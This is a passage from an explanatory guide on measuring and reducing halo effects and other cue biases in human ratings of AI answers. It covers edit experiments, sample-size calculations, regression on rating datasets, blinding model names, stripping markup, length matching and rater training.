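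Sharma and colleagues think the association mostly reflects real coverage, but acknowledge that the judges may have favored length even when checking individual points. They propose varying a report's length while holding its information constant. A project with human raters could do the same by shortening an answer without losing any required point, then checking whether its accuracy scores fall. It could also add a missing point in as few words as possible and see whether raters reward it as much as they reward a longer answer.

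Broader coverage can also bring more inaccurate citations, which a count of required points can miss. Google's reports contained an average of 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, while Perplexity's contained 31, 90% of them accurate. A typical Google report therefore had about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity. A researcher who will check every source may prefer the longer report because it offers three times as many useful leads, but someone who relies on it unchecked would take on seven times as many inaccurate citations.

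## Measuring the halo in a set of ratings

The most convincing way to find out whether a cue sways raters is to change only that cue. An auditor can also show raters an answer under the wrong prompt, run a regression on existing ratings, or check how strongly scores for different qualities correlate. Each method gives weaker evidence than the one before it about what caused the ratings, but the weaker methods are usually cheaper.

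### Editing one cue

In an edit experiment, the auditor takes a sample of the project's real answers and makes a second version of each that differs in a single cue, such as a paragraph turned into a bulleted list. The auditor checks that both versions make the same claims. Raters then compare the two versions, ideally mixed in with their ordinary work so that they don't know which pairs are tests.

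The order of the versions should be random. Some raters favor whichever answer appears first, so if the bulleted version always came first, they would seem to prefer bullet points. Raters should be asked about accuracy where possible, because it may be partly legitimate to prefer one version overall.

Small biases need large experiments. Auditors usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real lean (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the version with the cue wins a proportion p of the votes, the number of pairs they need is approximately

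$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.418 = 1.398. Dividing by 0.05 gives 27.96, and squaring that gives about 780 pairs.

| True win rate | Log-odds | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |
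| 70% | 0.85 | 47 |

Even a 55% win rate would increase the model's odds of using the cue about sevenfold if DPO fitted it exactly at β = 0.1.

The formula assumes that votes are independent, which they are not if a few people cast most of them. Suppose ten raters judge 78 pairs each, and two votes by the same rater have a correlation of just 0.02. The 780 votes then carry roughly as much information about raters in general as 310 independent votes. Recruiting more raters helps more than giving more pairs to the same ten.

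If 30% of comparisons end in a tie, the project needs about 1,120 pairs to get 780 decisive votes. But a tie is the correct answer when raters are judging accuracy, so the tie rate is informative too. Another option is to show each rater only one version and ask for a score, as Gulati and colleagues did with the beauty filter. This hides the comparison from raters, and detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) takes about 390 ratings of each version.

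*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) shows how a small sample can mislead. A 20-person pilot suggested that readers found AI-altered posts more trustworthy and more transparent, but the main study found no difference on either scale, with narrow confidence intervals. Participants who said they judged posts by whether they "sounded like AI" did rate the altered ones lower, so some raters can react to AI alteration even when the average effect is near zero.

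### What people preferred in edited answers

Zhang and colleagues used only AI judges in their formatting tests. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran similar tests with human judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more agreeable to the user, or vaguer. For each of the five cues, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers and took the majority verdict.

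People strongly preferred lists. The paper reports that models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and that reward models favored lists as often as people did, so the human majority apparently chose the list in roughly nine pairs out of ten. Because majority voting amplifies a shared preference, individual raters would need to pick the list only about 80% of the time to produce that result.

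In the existing preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the structured answer won only 65.5% of the time when the other answer had no structure. They suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. They also told participants to pay close attention to formatting, which may have contributed. An edit experiment can therefore show that a cue has an effect but overstate how much it matters in ordinary pairs, where raters also weigh other differences. Participants also chose the answer they preferred, so part of their liking for lists may be legitimate.

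People liked the other cues less. They chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, while AI evaluators chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Across all five cues, the correlation between an answer having more of a cue and people choosing it averaged −0.12. The correlation for lists was positive, so people must have disliked at least some of the other changes. With 100 pairs per cue, the experiment could reliably detect only a majority preference of about 64% or more, so it could have missed a modest human preference for flattery.

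### When an edit changes more than the cue

Changing only the length of an answer is hard. In an example from the same paper, the short answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a claim about the hormone cortisol, and it weakens "improves" to "may experience". A rater comparing the two answers for accuracy would be judging different claims.

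Language models also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. If the original answer is gloomy and full of typos, a cheerful rewrite will likely fix the typos too, and a rater may prefer it for its spelling rather than its tone.

The solution is to rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o first makes the gloomy answer cheerful, then makes the cheerful version gloomy again. The auditor compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the comparison should isolate the effect of tone.

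Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the cue is present. Length probably fails the first condition, since a model may invent claims when it lengthens an answer and drop claims when it shortens one. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues later used it to make pairs for human raters. For formatting, a short program that strips out the bold and bullet marks is safer than either kind of rewrite because it doesn't change the words.

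Adding a cue can also have a different effect from removing it, and Reber and colleagues found that the difference can be substantial in reward models. A team considering removing headings from its answers should test that change directly, rather than assume its effect is the reverse of adding headings to plain text.

### Showing an answer under the wrong prompt

An edit experiment can only measure cues the auditor thought to test. The mismatched-answer test is a more direct way to look for the halo. The auditor worsens a rater's overall impression of an answer and checks whether scores for unrelated qualities fall.

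Hosking and colleagues ran this test in the 2023 paper that contains the assertiveness experiment. They showed crowdworkers a prompt with two answers from the same model, one of which the model had written for a different prompt. For example, pairing a recipe for sloe gin with a request to summarize a news article makes the recipe irrelevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true. Crowdworkers should therefore mark the swapped answer as irrelevant more often, but mark factual errors in it just as often as before.

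The crowdworkers correctly penalized the mismatched answers for irrelevance and for inconsistency with the request, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed an early opinion of each answer, which then influenced how they judged each type of error.

Unclear instructions are an unlikely explanation, because the workers had read instructions to judge each error separately and to pass a correct but irrelevant answer on factuality and contradiction. They weren't careless, since they gave the mismatched answer the lower rating in over 97% of these pairs. They also didn't tick every box, because their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse.

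Some workers may have counted a true statement as factually wrong because it was the wrong answer to the question. That could explain some of the extra factual errors. It less plausibly explains the extra contradictions, since whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt.

A project can run the test by showing each answer under its own prompt or a different one, chosen at random, and comparing how often raters report factual errors in the two groups. Random assignment makes the real error rates equal on average, so the project doesn't need to check any facts. In the paper's first experiment, workers reported factual errors in roughly 4 to 8% of each system's outputs. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435 answers in each group.

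The test's main weakness is that it uses an extreme case, an answer to the wrong question. The result shows that a bad impression can spread to other scores, but not how much a slightly clumsy tone would affect them, or whether a good impression hides errors to the same degree. A milder version could add a greeting that the user had asked the model to leave out, which would break an instruction without changing any of the answer's facts.

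### Regression on answers to the same prompt

Most projects already have thousands of ratings of unedited answers. A regression on these ratings can estimate how they vary with a cue while holding other measured features constant, but it can't control for anything the auditor didn't measure. Reber and colleagues describe a dataset in which negative answers happen to have more typos, so a scorer who judges only spelling appears to dislike negativity.

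Comparing answers to the same prompt removes some of these problems. Chen and colleagues did this in October 2026 with the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people had rated 29,347 answers. At the start of each of 7,978 conversations, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer, such as its length and its similarity to the prompt, and fitted this model:

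$$\text{rating}=\text{conversation}+\sum_k \beta_k\,\text{feature}_k+\text{AI model}+\text{position}+\text{error}$$

The conversation term absorbs everything that the answers to one message share, including the topic and how generously the participant rates. The AI model term absorbs each system's average popularity, and the position term absorbs any advantage from where an answer appeared on the screen. Each β is then the difference in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature, compared with other answers to the same message.

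| Feature | Difference in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, but it accounted for only a small part of the differences in ratings, which spanned 52 points within a typical conversation. The AI model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%.

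Longer answers also seemed more factual to participants, who rated the factuality of their favorite opening answer after each conversation. The rating was 0.09 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation by which that answer was longer than the alternatives. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how informative the text was, had almost no association with the rating (0.01).

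This is consistent with a halo effect, but nobody checked whether the answers were true. Longer answers may have contained more facts in total, and participants may have noticed. The analysis also can't show whether length improved participants' overall impression, which then raised their factuality ratings, or whether they took length directly as a sign of research.

Chen and colleagues partly addressed the concern that better models write longer answers. Later in each conversation, participants chose between two answers from the same model, and length still predicted higher ratings, by 1.84 points. Differences between models may have inflated the first, larger figure, but the change in timing could also explain the gap.

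The edit experiment also suggests caution. The people in it did not generally prefer more of every cue, and AI evaluators overvalued the artificially lengthened answers compared with people. Part of the 5.56 points in PRISM probably reflects the content of longer answers.

### Differences between raters

The weight given to length also varied considerably between people. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants would give longer answers lower ratings.

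Identifying these people is much harder than showing that they exist. Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's weights separately from each half of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. In their simulations, a correlation this low is normal when people have a median of six conversations each. The simulated correlation for length was 0.044, and by the standard formula for how reliability grows with data, raising it to 0.70 would take about 150 conversations per person. A professional rater may do that many comparisons in a few weeks, but an auditor with only a handful of ratings per person should not accuse anyone of favoring long answers.

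Asking raters why they chose an answer is a poor substitute for measuring cues. In PRISM, participants' reasons closely followed how they perceived the answer but were only weakly associated with measured features such as length. For example, participants who thought an answer was factual tended to say they chose it for that reason. A rater can honestly report choosing the more factual answer even if its length made it seem factual.

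The PRISM data date from late 2023, and the researchers capped the length of the answers, which had a median of 57 words. The weight on length may well be different for today's models. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length only up to a point, after which repetition became a problem. A current project should therefore run the regression on its own ratings instead of reusing the 5.56. A later section describes a related regression that leaderboards use to adjust their rankings.

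### Correlations between different qualities

The easiest way to check for a halo is to measure how strongly scores for different qualities correlate. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) give an example from HUMAINE, a project that compares chatbots using large samples of the public. In its pilot, 514 Americans each did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip, with a different model for each. They then rated their experience on 30 scales, including accuracy, tone and transparency.

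Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a smaller set of underlying dimensions that could explain many correlated ratings. They first tried to fit five predefined dimensions, but the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings gave no basis for treating the two as separate. The researchers settled on four broader groups.

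The ratings within each group were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.89 and 0.97. (Alpha approaches 1 when ratings rise and fall together.) The eight ratings of task performance and reasoning had an alpha of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.80 between pairs of ratings. Petrova and colleagues conclude that people don't seem to make fine distinctions between many of these qualities.

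A halo could produce this pattern, but so could true halo, because a model that reasons well usually completes tasks well too. HUMAINE's main study, in which 23,404 people compared 28 models, offers some evidence against an overwhelming halo. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. So in at least 55% of comparisons, people preferred one model overall but neither on trust. Some models also ranked very differently on different qualities. Grok-3, for example, came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. The ties don't show whether people judged trust independently in the remaining comparisons.

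Weak correlations are equally hard to interpret. In *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three researchers scored 200 pieces of AI-written feedback on student assignments for 16 qualities. Their scores for several qualities correlated positively with each other, whereas an AI reviewer's scores for 2,000 other pieces were almost uncorrelated. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to a halo in the human scores.

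The AI reviewer's correlations could be weaker for other reasons. It gave most tutoring models average content scores of about 91 to 99 out of 100, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly. It may also have missed real connections between the qualities. Without an independent measure of the feedback's quality, the comparison can't show which set of correlations is closer to the truth.

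It is more informative to compare correlations between one person's ratings with correlations between different people's ratings. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group marked errors and then gave an overall score, while another group gave only an overall score. For almost every type of error, the error marks correlated more strongly with the first group's overall scores than with the second group's. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which looking for errors made those errors count for more. A personal halo would have the same effect. Neither explanation covers a cue that sways everybody, which would raise both correlations.

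### Residual halo

Measuring residual halo starts with an attempt to remove the real correlation between criteria statistically. A model predicts each score from the overall quality of the work, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual score minus this prediction. If the model predicts 3 for argument and 4 for grammar, but the rater gives the essay 4 and 5, both residuals are +1. Residual halo is the average correlation between a rater's residuals for different criteria. If these residuals tend to be high or low together, the rater's general impression of each essay may be responsible.

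In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) calculated the residual halo for trained raters who had scored two sets of American student essays. The raw correlations between their scores for different traits ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. Sunkavalli warns that such correlations are not evidence of halo by themselves, because real differences in writing ability account for most of them. The residual halo depended heavily on whose scores went into the model.

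| Essays | Human raters modeled alone | Human raters modeled with AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Both figures describe the same people and use the same kind of statistic. They probably differ because the model estimates each essay's quality from the scores that essay receives. With only two raters, each provides half the evidence, so the estimate includes much of each rater's general impression. With 11 AI judges added, each person has far less influence on the estimate, and more of the impression remains in the residuals. Neither figure is clearly right, because the AI judges' shared view of an essay may also be wrong.

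Sunkavalli's original comparison used different essays for people and AI judges, and suggested that the AI judges had at least as much halo as trained people. That conclusion reversed when he modeled both together on the same essays, where no AI judge had more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. He considers the question unresolved.

A residual halo of 0.30 therefore means little on its own, and auditors can't compare it with a figure from another project. Residual halo is more useful for comparing two rating procedures on the same essays. When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper AI judges to score each criterion in a separate request instead of all at once, their median residual halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

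## Hiding cues from raters

To keep cues outside the answer from swaying raters, a project can hide or equalize them without changing the text. These cues include the model's name, whether the author was human or AI, the response time and the answer's position on the screen. Formatting, length and tone are part of the text, so controlling them means editing the answers or choosing which ones to compare. Either approach can remove some of what raters should judge.

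### Model names and authorship labels

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's reputation affects how people rate it. Each of 162 people worked with one of six OpenAI or Anthropic models, after reading a page that introduced it as itself, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence higher than people who expected a weaker one (d = 0.66). They also rated it more useful and easier to use (d = 0.43).

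Three tasks later, the gap in ratings had narrowed but not closed. Some of the narrowing probably reflected real differences in quality, because the people who expected a weaker model were using better models on average. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not on how it was introduced. People rated the whole system, so the effect on ratings of a single answer may differ.

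Labelling a text as written by a human or an AI also changes how people judge it. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) asked crowdworkers to choose between human and AI texts with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) did the same with 556 people, who chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. The table shows how often people chose the text that a human had really written.

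| Texts | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary passages | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

The last two columns differ only in the labels, so half the difference between them, in log-odds, is the advantage of being labeled human. This advantage is 0.67 to 0.81 in the three tasks by Zhu and colleagues, and 0.28 for the literary passages. If two texts were equally good, the one labeled human would win 66 to 69% of the votes in the first three tasks and 57% in the last. The literary labels also named the French author Raymond Queneau, so his prestige may account for part of that smaller effect.

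Labels affect some ratings more than others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice with an AI label as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) than advice with a human label, but equally easy to understand. Readers know whether they understand a text but may have to guess whether it is reliable.

The label can also affect ratings less than the text does. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), labelling advice as human-written raised its rated quality (d = 0.26), but the AI-written advice scored higher than the human-written advice under either label (d = 0.53).

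Not every experiment finds a penalty for AI. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction, although participants thought the stories labeled human had taken far longer to write. With 254 participants in three groups, the experiment would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports a consistent penalty for creative writing across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants.

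In most preference projects, raters know that every answer comes from an AI, so this penalty applies to both answers in a comparison and largely cancels. It biases comparisons when a project mixes in answers by human experts, for example to check how close a model is to expert quality. Raters should then see no hint of which answers the experts wrote.

### Response time and order

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which started each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at an average of 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20 (d of about 0.3 for either longer wait compared with the shortest). They rated usefulness reliably higher only after 9 seconds, and the delay had no detectable effect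 on clarity or trust.

People wrote their own prompts, so the answers differed, but random assignment should have balanced those differences on average. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

A larger study of real votes found no such benefit from waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture where visitors compare two anonymous models. Answers that streamed more slowly because of congestion did not win detectably more often, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

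The way the text appeared mattered far more. When a model had already answered a prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which unfolded on the screen, or displayed a stored one all at once. Across 265 stored texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once, a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds. The opponents may have differed between the two conditions, but a comparison of answers to the same prompt gave a similar penalty for appearing at once, 25.8 points.

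Voters also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared at once. Its accuracy had not changed, so this looks like illusory halo. The site's designers had expected voters to favor faster answers, which is a good reason to equalize a cue even when nobody is sure which way it biases ratings.

A project can hide differences in speed from raters by waiting until both answers are complete and then revealing them at the same pace. If users care about speed, the project can measure it separately. For votes it has already collected, it can only adjust for loading time statistically.

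The project can't hide the order of two answers from raters, so it should randomize the order, as in an edit experiment. The preference stored for any one pair may still be due to position, so the project should show important pairs in both orders, with different raters for each order.

### Anonymous comparison and recognizable styles

Anonymous side-by-side comparison combines several of these precautions. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear immediately after the vote, and votes cast after that don't count towards the rankings. *SlopBench* (2026), which asks visitors to pick the sloppier of two texts, also randomizes which side each text appears on and sets a minimum reading time. *RSI Arena* (2026) discards votes from people who did not have time to read both answers.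 After all its checks, it kept 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes.

Raters may still work out which model wrote an answer when its name is hidden. A model may identify itself in its answer, and software should remove any pair where this happens. Style is harder to disguise. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes habits such as routine praise, formulaic contrasts and stock invitations to continue. Regular voters may learn which habits belong to which model if they see the names after each vote. A public site may accept this because the reveal is part of the fun, but a paid project has no reason to show the names.

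Hiding model names can do little to reduce bias in AI judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions. With names hidden, they placed their own model's answers an average of 1.24 positions too high. Showing the names reduced this bias slightly, by 0.09 positions. The judges may have recognized their own style or just liked it. People may be worse at recognizing a model, but they can also like a familiar style.

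Raters may also guess the source when nobody has mentioned it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyzed 2,300 judgements in which people rated poems knowing nothing about the authors. People who rated a poem more highly were more likely to guess that a human had written it. They gave the rating first, so liking the poem may have shaped the guess, but they could also have formed the guess while reading.

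Research outside AI suggests that blinding reduces bias but doesn't reliably remove it. In 2017, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin reported an experiment at a computer science conference, where two reviewers of each paper saw the authors' names and two did not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities. But blinded reviewers sometimes identify authors anyway. Le Goues and colleagues (2018) found that 10 to 26% of reviews at three software conferences included a correct guess.

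The evidence for anonymous marking is less encouraging. Hinton and Higson (2017) examined twelve years of university marks and found that introducing it barely changed the gaps between demographic groups. The gaps were already small and may have had causes other than biased marking, so the result doesn't show that anonymity failed to prevent bias. Anonymous markers also still see spelling errors, which can lower marks for content, as the research on essays showed.

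### Removing markup

Formatting is the easiest part of an answer to hide, because a short program can strip it from both answers in a pair. The project can then compare votes on the unformatted pairs with votes on the originals to see how many results depended on formatting.

Some markup carries meaning. Indentation can determine what Python code does, a table shows which number belongs to which row, and a link may be the only citation for a claim. Removing strikethrough is especially risky because it turns a retracted statement back into an assertion. The program should leave code, tables, equations and the numbers of ordered steps unchanged, and print each link's address as text.

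A second program can confirm that stripping the markup left the words and their order unchanged, and a person can read a sample of answers that contained tables or nested lists. That person should also check that the answers are still readable, because a list of short fragments may be clear with bullets and barely readable without them. Stripping the markup can therefore penalize the model that used lists well.

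### Comparing answers of similar length

A project can control for length without editing answers by pairing ones that are already about equally long. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, that does this. AlpacaEval uses one fixed reference answer for each prompt, while AdapAlpaca chooses a reference in the same length range as the answer being tested. Models trained with DPO gained less on AdapAlpaca than on AlpacaEval, which suggests that extra length produced part of their apparent improvement.

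The judge was GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how human votes would change. Hu and colleagues also argue that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. When they pasted the same answer three times, the longer version won less than half of its comparisons with the original.

If their argument is right, matching length also removes a real advantage of thorough answers. It can also hide padding, because a 400-word answer that gives a one-line fact will be compared with another 400-word answer, and the comparison won't show that both are far too long. Matching can't remove errors or hedges, because nobody rewrites the text, but the matched pairs may cover an unusual set of prompts. The project should check which kinds of request dropped out, and keep some unmatched pairs to learn what length raters prefer.

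### Rewriting both answers in one style

Tone and phrasing are harder to equalize. A language model can rewrite both answers in the same neutral style, which hides cheerfulness, stock phrases and much of what makes a model recognizable, but this method is the most likely to damage the content.

Wu and colleagues cite research in which AI edits changed writers' intended meaning even when the AI was told only to correct grammar. Earlier sections described rewrites that dropped references and made unrequested typo fixes. If a rewriter silently corrects half the errors in an answer with four and an answer with two, the weaker answer improves more, and the gap between them shrinks from two errors to one.

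In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) developed a more controlled method for rewriting AI answers to questions from online forums. It masks passages that explain too much, then fills the gaps under instructions to preserve the answer's stance and facts. The rewritten answers won 67.4% of comparisons with real forum posts, but people still judged the real posts to be human-written more often than the rewritten ones. Even a careful rewrite may leave signs of where a text came from.

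The passages it masks include causal explanations and links between claims and evidence. Shortening these may suit a forum, but a rater judging a medical or mathematical answer needs them. A rewriter for a rating project should be told to keep every reason, number, warning and reference, including any that are wrong.

Before using the rewrites, someone should mark every known error and every hedge in a sample of the originals, then check that each one survives in the rewrite. "May reduce the risk" must not become "reduces the risk", and a wrong date must stay wrong. Planting a few extra errors makes the test harder to pass by luck. If 60 items are marked and all survive, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 5%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 items, again with no losses. The checker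 should also look for mistakes or caveats that the rewriter added.

### What to hide and when

Every project should hide model names and authorship, reveal both answers in the same way, and randomize their order. These steps take little effort and don't change the answers' text. Projects should also use software to catch answers that name the model that wrote them, and should not tell raters the names afterwards.

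Raters should see edited answers only in an audit sample. Removing markup should come first because it takes little effort and a program can check it. Matching length comes next, and rewriting is reserved for questions about tone that can't be answered with the other two methods. Using edited answers for all ratings would also weaken training, because votes on plain versions don't fully apply to the formatted originals, and a model trained on those originals would get no guidance about when a table or list helps.

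Some cues can't be hidden because they are part of what the answer claims or does. These include hedges, agreement with the user, refusals and the extra facts in a long answer. The project has to deal with them by training raters, asking better questions or correcting the ratings afterward.

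## Training raters and changing what they are asked

When a project can't hide a cue from raters, it can still influence how they respond to the cue by training them or changing their task, for example by asking for separate scores or requiring fact checks. Most research on training comes from job appraisal, where psychologists have compared two main approaches. Rater error training warns raters about halo and other common mistakes. Frame-of-reference training teaches them what good and bad work looks like for each quality they rate, and it has a much better record of improving accuracy.

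### Warning raters about halo

Warning people about halo changes their scores. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), college students rated videotaped actors who performed two jobs from scripts. Training reduced halo, more for one job than the other, but did not make the ratings more accurate.

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to receive error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The accuracy training taught them to use the rating scale and to watch for the behavior it described. Error training reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged, while accuracy training made the ratings more accurate. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training, so adding error training seems to have undone some of the benefit.

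A likely explanation is that raters learn to spread their scores out. Raters who are told that similar scores are a sign of bias can appear less biased this way without looking at the work any more closely. The invented example below shows one rater's scores out of 5 for four AI answers, with accuracy first and clarity second.

| Answer | True scores | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
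| A | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| B | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| C | 4, 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| D | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 |

The true correlation between accuracy and clarity is 0.80. The correlation between the rater's scores falls from 1 before the warning to 0.71 after it, which is closer to the true value. A manager who checked only the correlation would think the training had worked, but the average error rises from 0.5 points to 0.75 because the rater changed the clarity scores without knowing which way to move them.

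*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found that measures of halo, leniency and range restriction (using only part of the scale) had an average correlation of 0.05 with measures of accuracy. It advises against using these three measures as indirect signs of accuracy. A project should therefore judge a training course by whether raters catch more known errors, not by whether their scores for different qualities become less alike.

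In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud tested several courses on 85 students and 42 employees. Those who took error training knew more about rating biases than the other groups did. But ratings of task performance came closest to the experts' ratings after a course that combined error training with three other kinds, including frame-of-reference training.

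That result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which adding error training to accuracy training made ratings worse. The combined course covered more material, though, so the warnings may not have been what helped. A warning can also lead to overcorrection, as may have happened when Oppenheimer's readers gave higher scores to the author of a faintly printed essay. Projects that mention halo to raters should also have them practice on real examples.

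### Teaching shared standards

Raters often disagree because they have different ideas of what a score means. In job ratings, Scullen and colleagues estimated in 2000 that the individual rater's own tendencies accounted for an average of 58% of the variation in scores. Frame-of-reference training tries to replace these private standards with a shared one. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a typical session, which lasts about 45 minutes:

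1. Participants receive the rating scales, and the trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the descriptions of points on its scale.
2. The trainer discusses examples of behavior at different levels of each quality.
3. Participants watch and rate a practice video of someone who is above average on some qualities and below average on others.
4. The group compares its ratings on a whiteboard. The trainer then gives the target score for each quality and explains it.

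A project that rates AI answers could follow the same steps. For accuracy, the trainer might define a serious error as one that would lead a user to a wrong decision, then show an answer with no errors, one with a wrong date and one with a dangerous dose. Each practice answer should be good in some ways and poor in others, like the person in the practice video. If a polished answer gives the wrong dose and a clumsy one gives the right dose, a rater who lets polish affect the accuracy rating will get both wrong and find out immediately.

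Two meta-analyses found that this kind of training improves accuracy. The effect size usually quoted from Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, is a d of 0.83. The figure usually quoted from *Rater training revisited*, a 2012 update by Roch, Woehr and colleagues, is 0.50. If accuracy scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained rater would be more accurate than 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. The smaller figure is safer to plan with because the update included more than four times as many studies.

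Roch and colleagues also found that one of the largest gains from training was in differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's scores for several people on one quality follow those people's true scores. This is encouraging for preference data, because a rater who compares two answers also has to put them in the right order.

Practice may be the most valuable part of a training session. *Rater training*, an experiment that tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback increased the benefit. The teaching content improved agreement between raters but not accuracy. The experiment's control group was also more demanding than those in earlier studies, whose weak controls made it easy for training to look effective. A project with only an hour for training should probably use most of it to have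 raters score examples and to explain the correct scores, rather than to lecture.

The training also has to suit the rating form. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, had 144 students rate videos of managers talking to a problem employee. Half judged how well the manager did on each quality, using a seven-point scale with examples beside the points. The other half counted how often the manager did particular things.

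One course taught students to judge how effective each behavior was. Another taught them to memorize the list of behaviors, keep a mental tally and put off judging them as good or bad. A third group did an unrelated role-play exercise. Among students who gave judgements, the course on judging produced the most accurate ratings, followed by the course on counting. Among students who counted behaviors, only the course on counting improved accuracy. Students also agreed with each other more when their course matched what their form asked for, whether judgements or counts.

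By analogy, raters who score an answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 need to learn what separates a 2 from a 4. Raters who mark individual mistakes need practice spotting them, and may gain little from discussing overall standards.

### How accuracy can improve without reducing halo

Gorman and colleagues combined data from four earlier studies to see what frame-of-reference training changes. Of 471 students, 302 received the training and 169 watched a general video about assessing performance. Everyone then rated two executives, one strong and one weak, who each held a meeting with an actor playing a subordinate.

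The training mainly helped students recognize poor performance. Both groups gave the strong executive similar scores, but untrained students rated the weak one too generously on five of six scales. The difference between the two executives accounted for 54.6% of the variation in trained students' scores, compared with 33.5% for untrained students.

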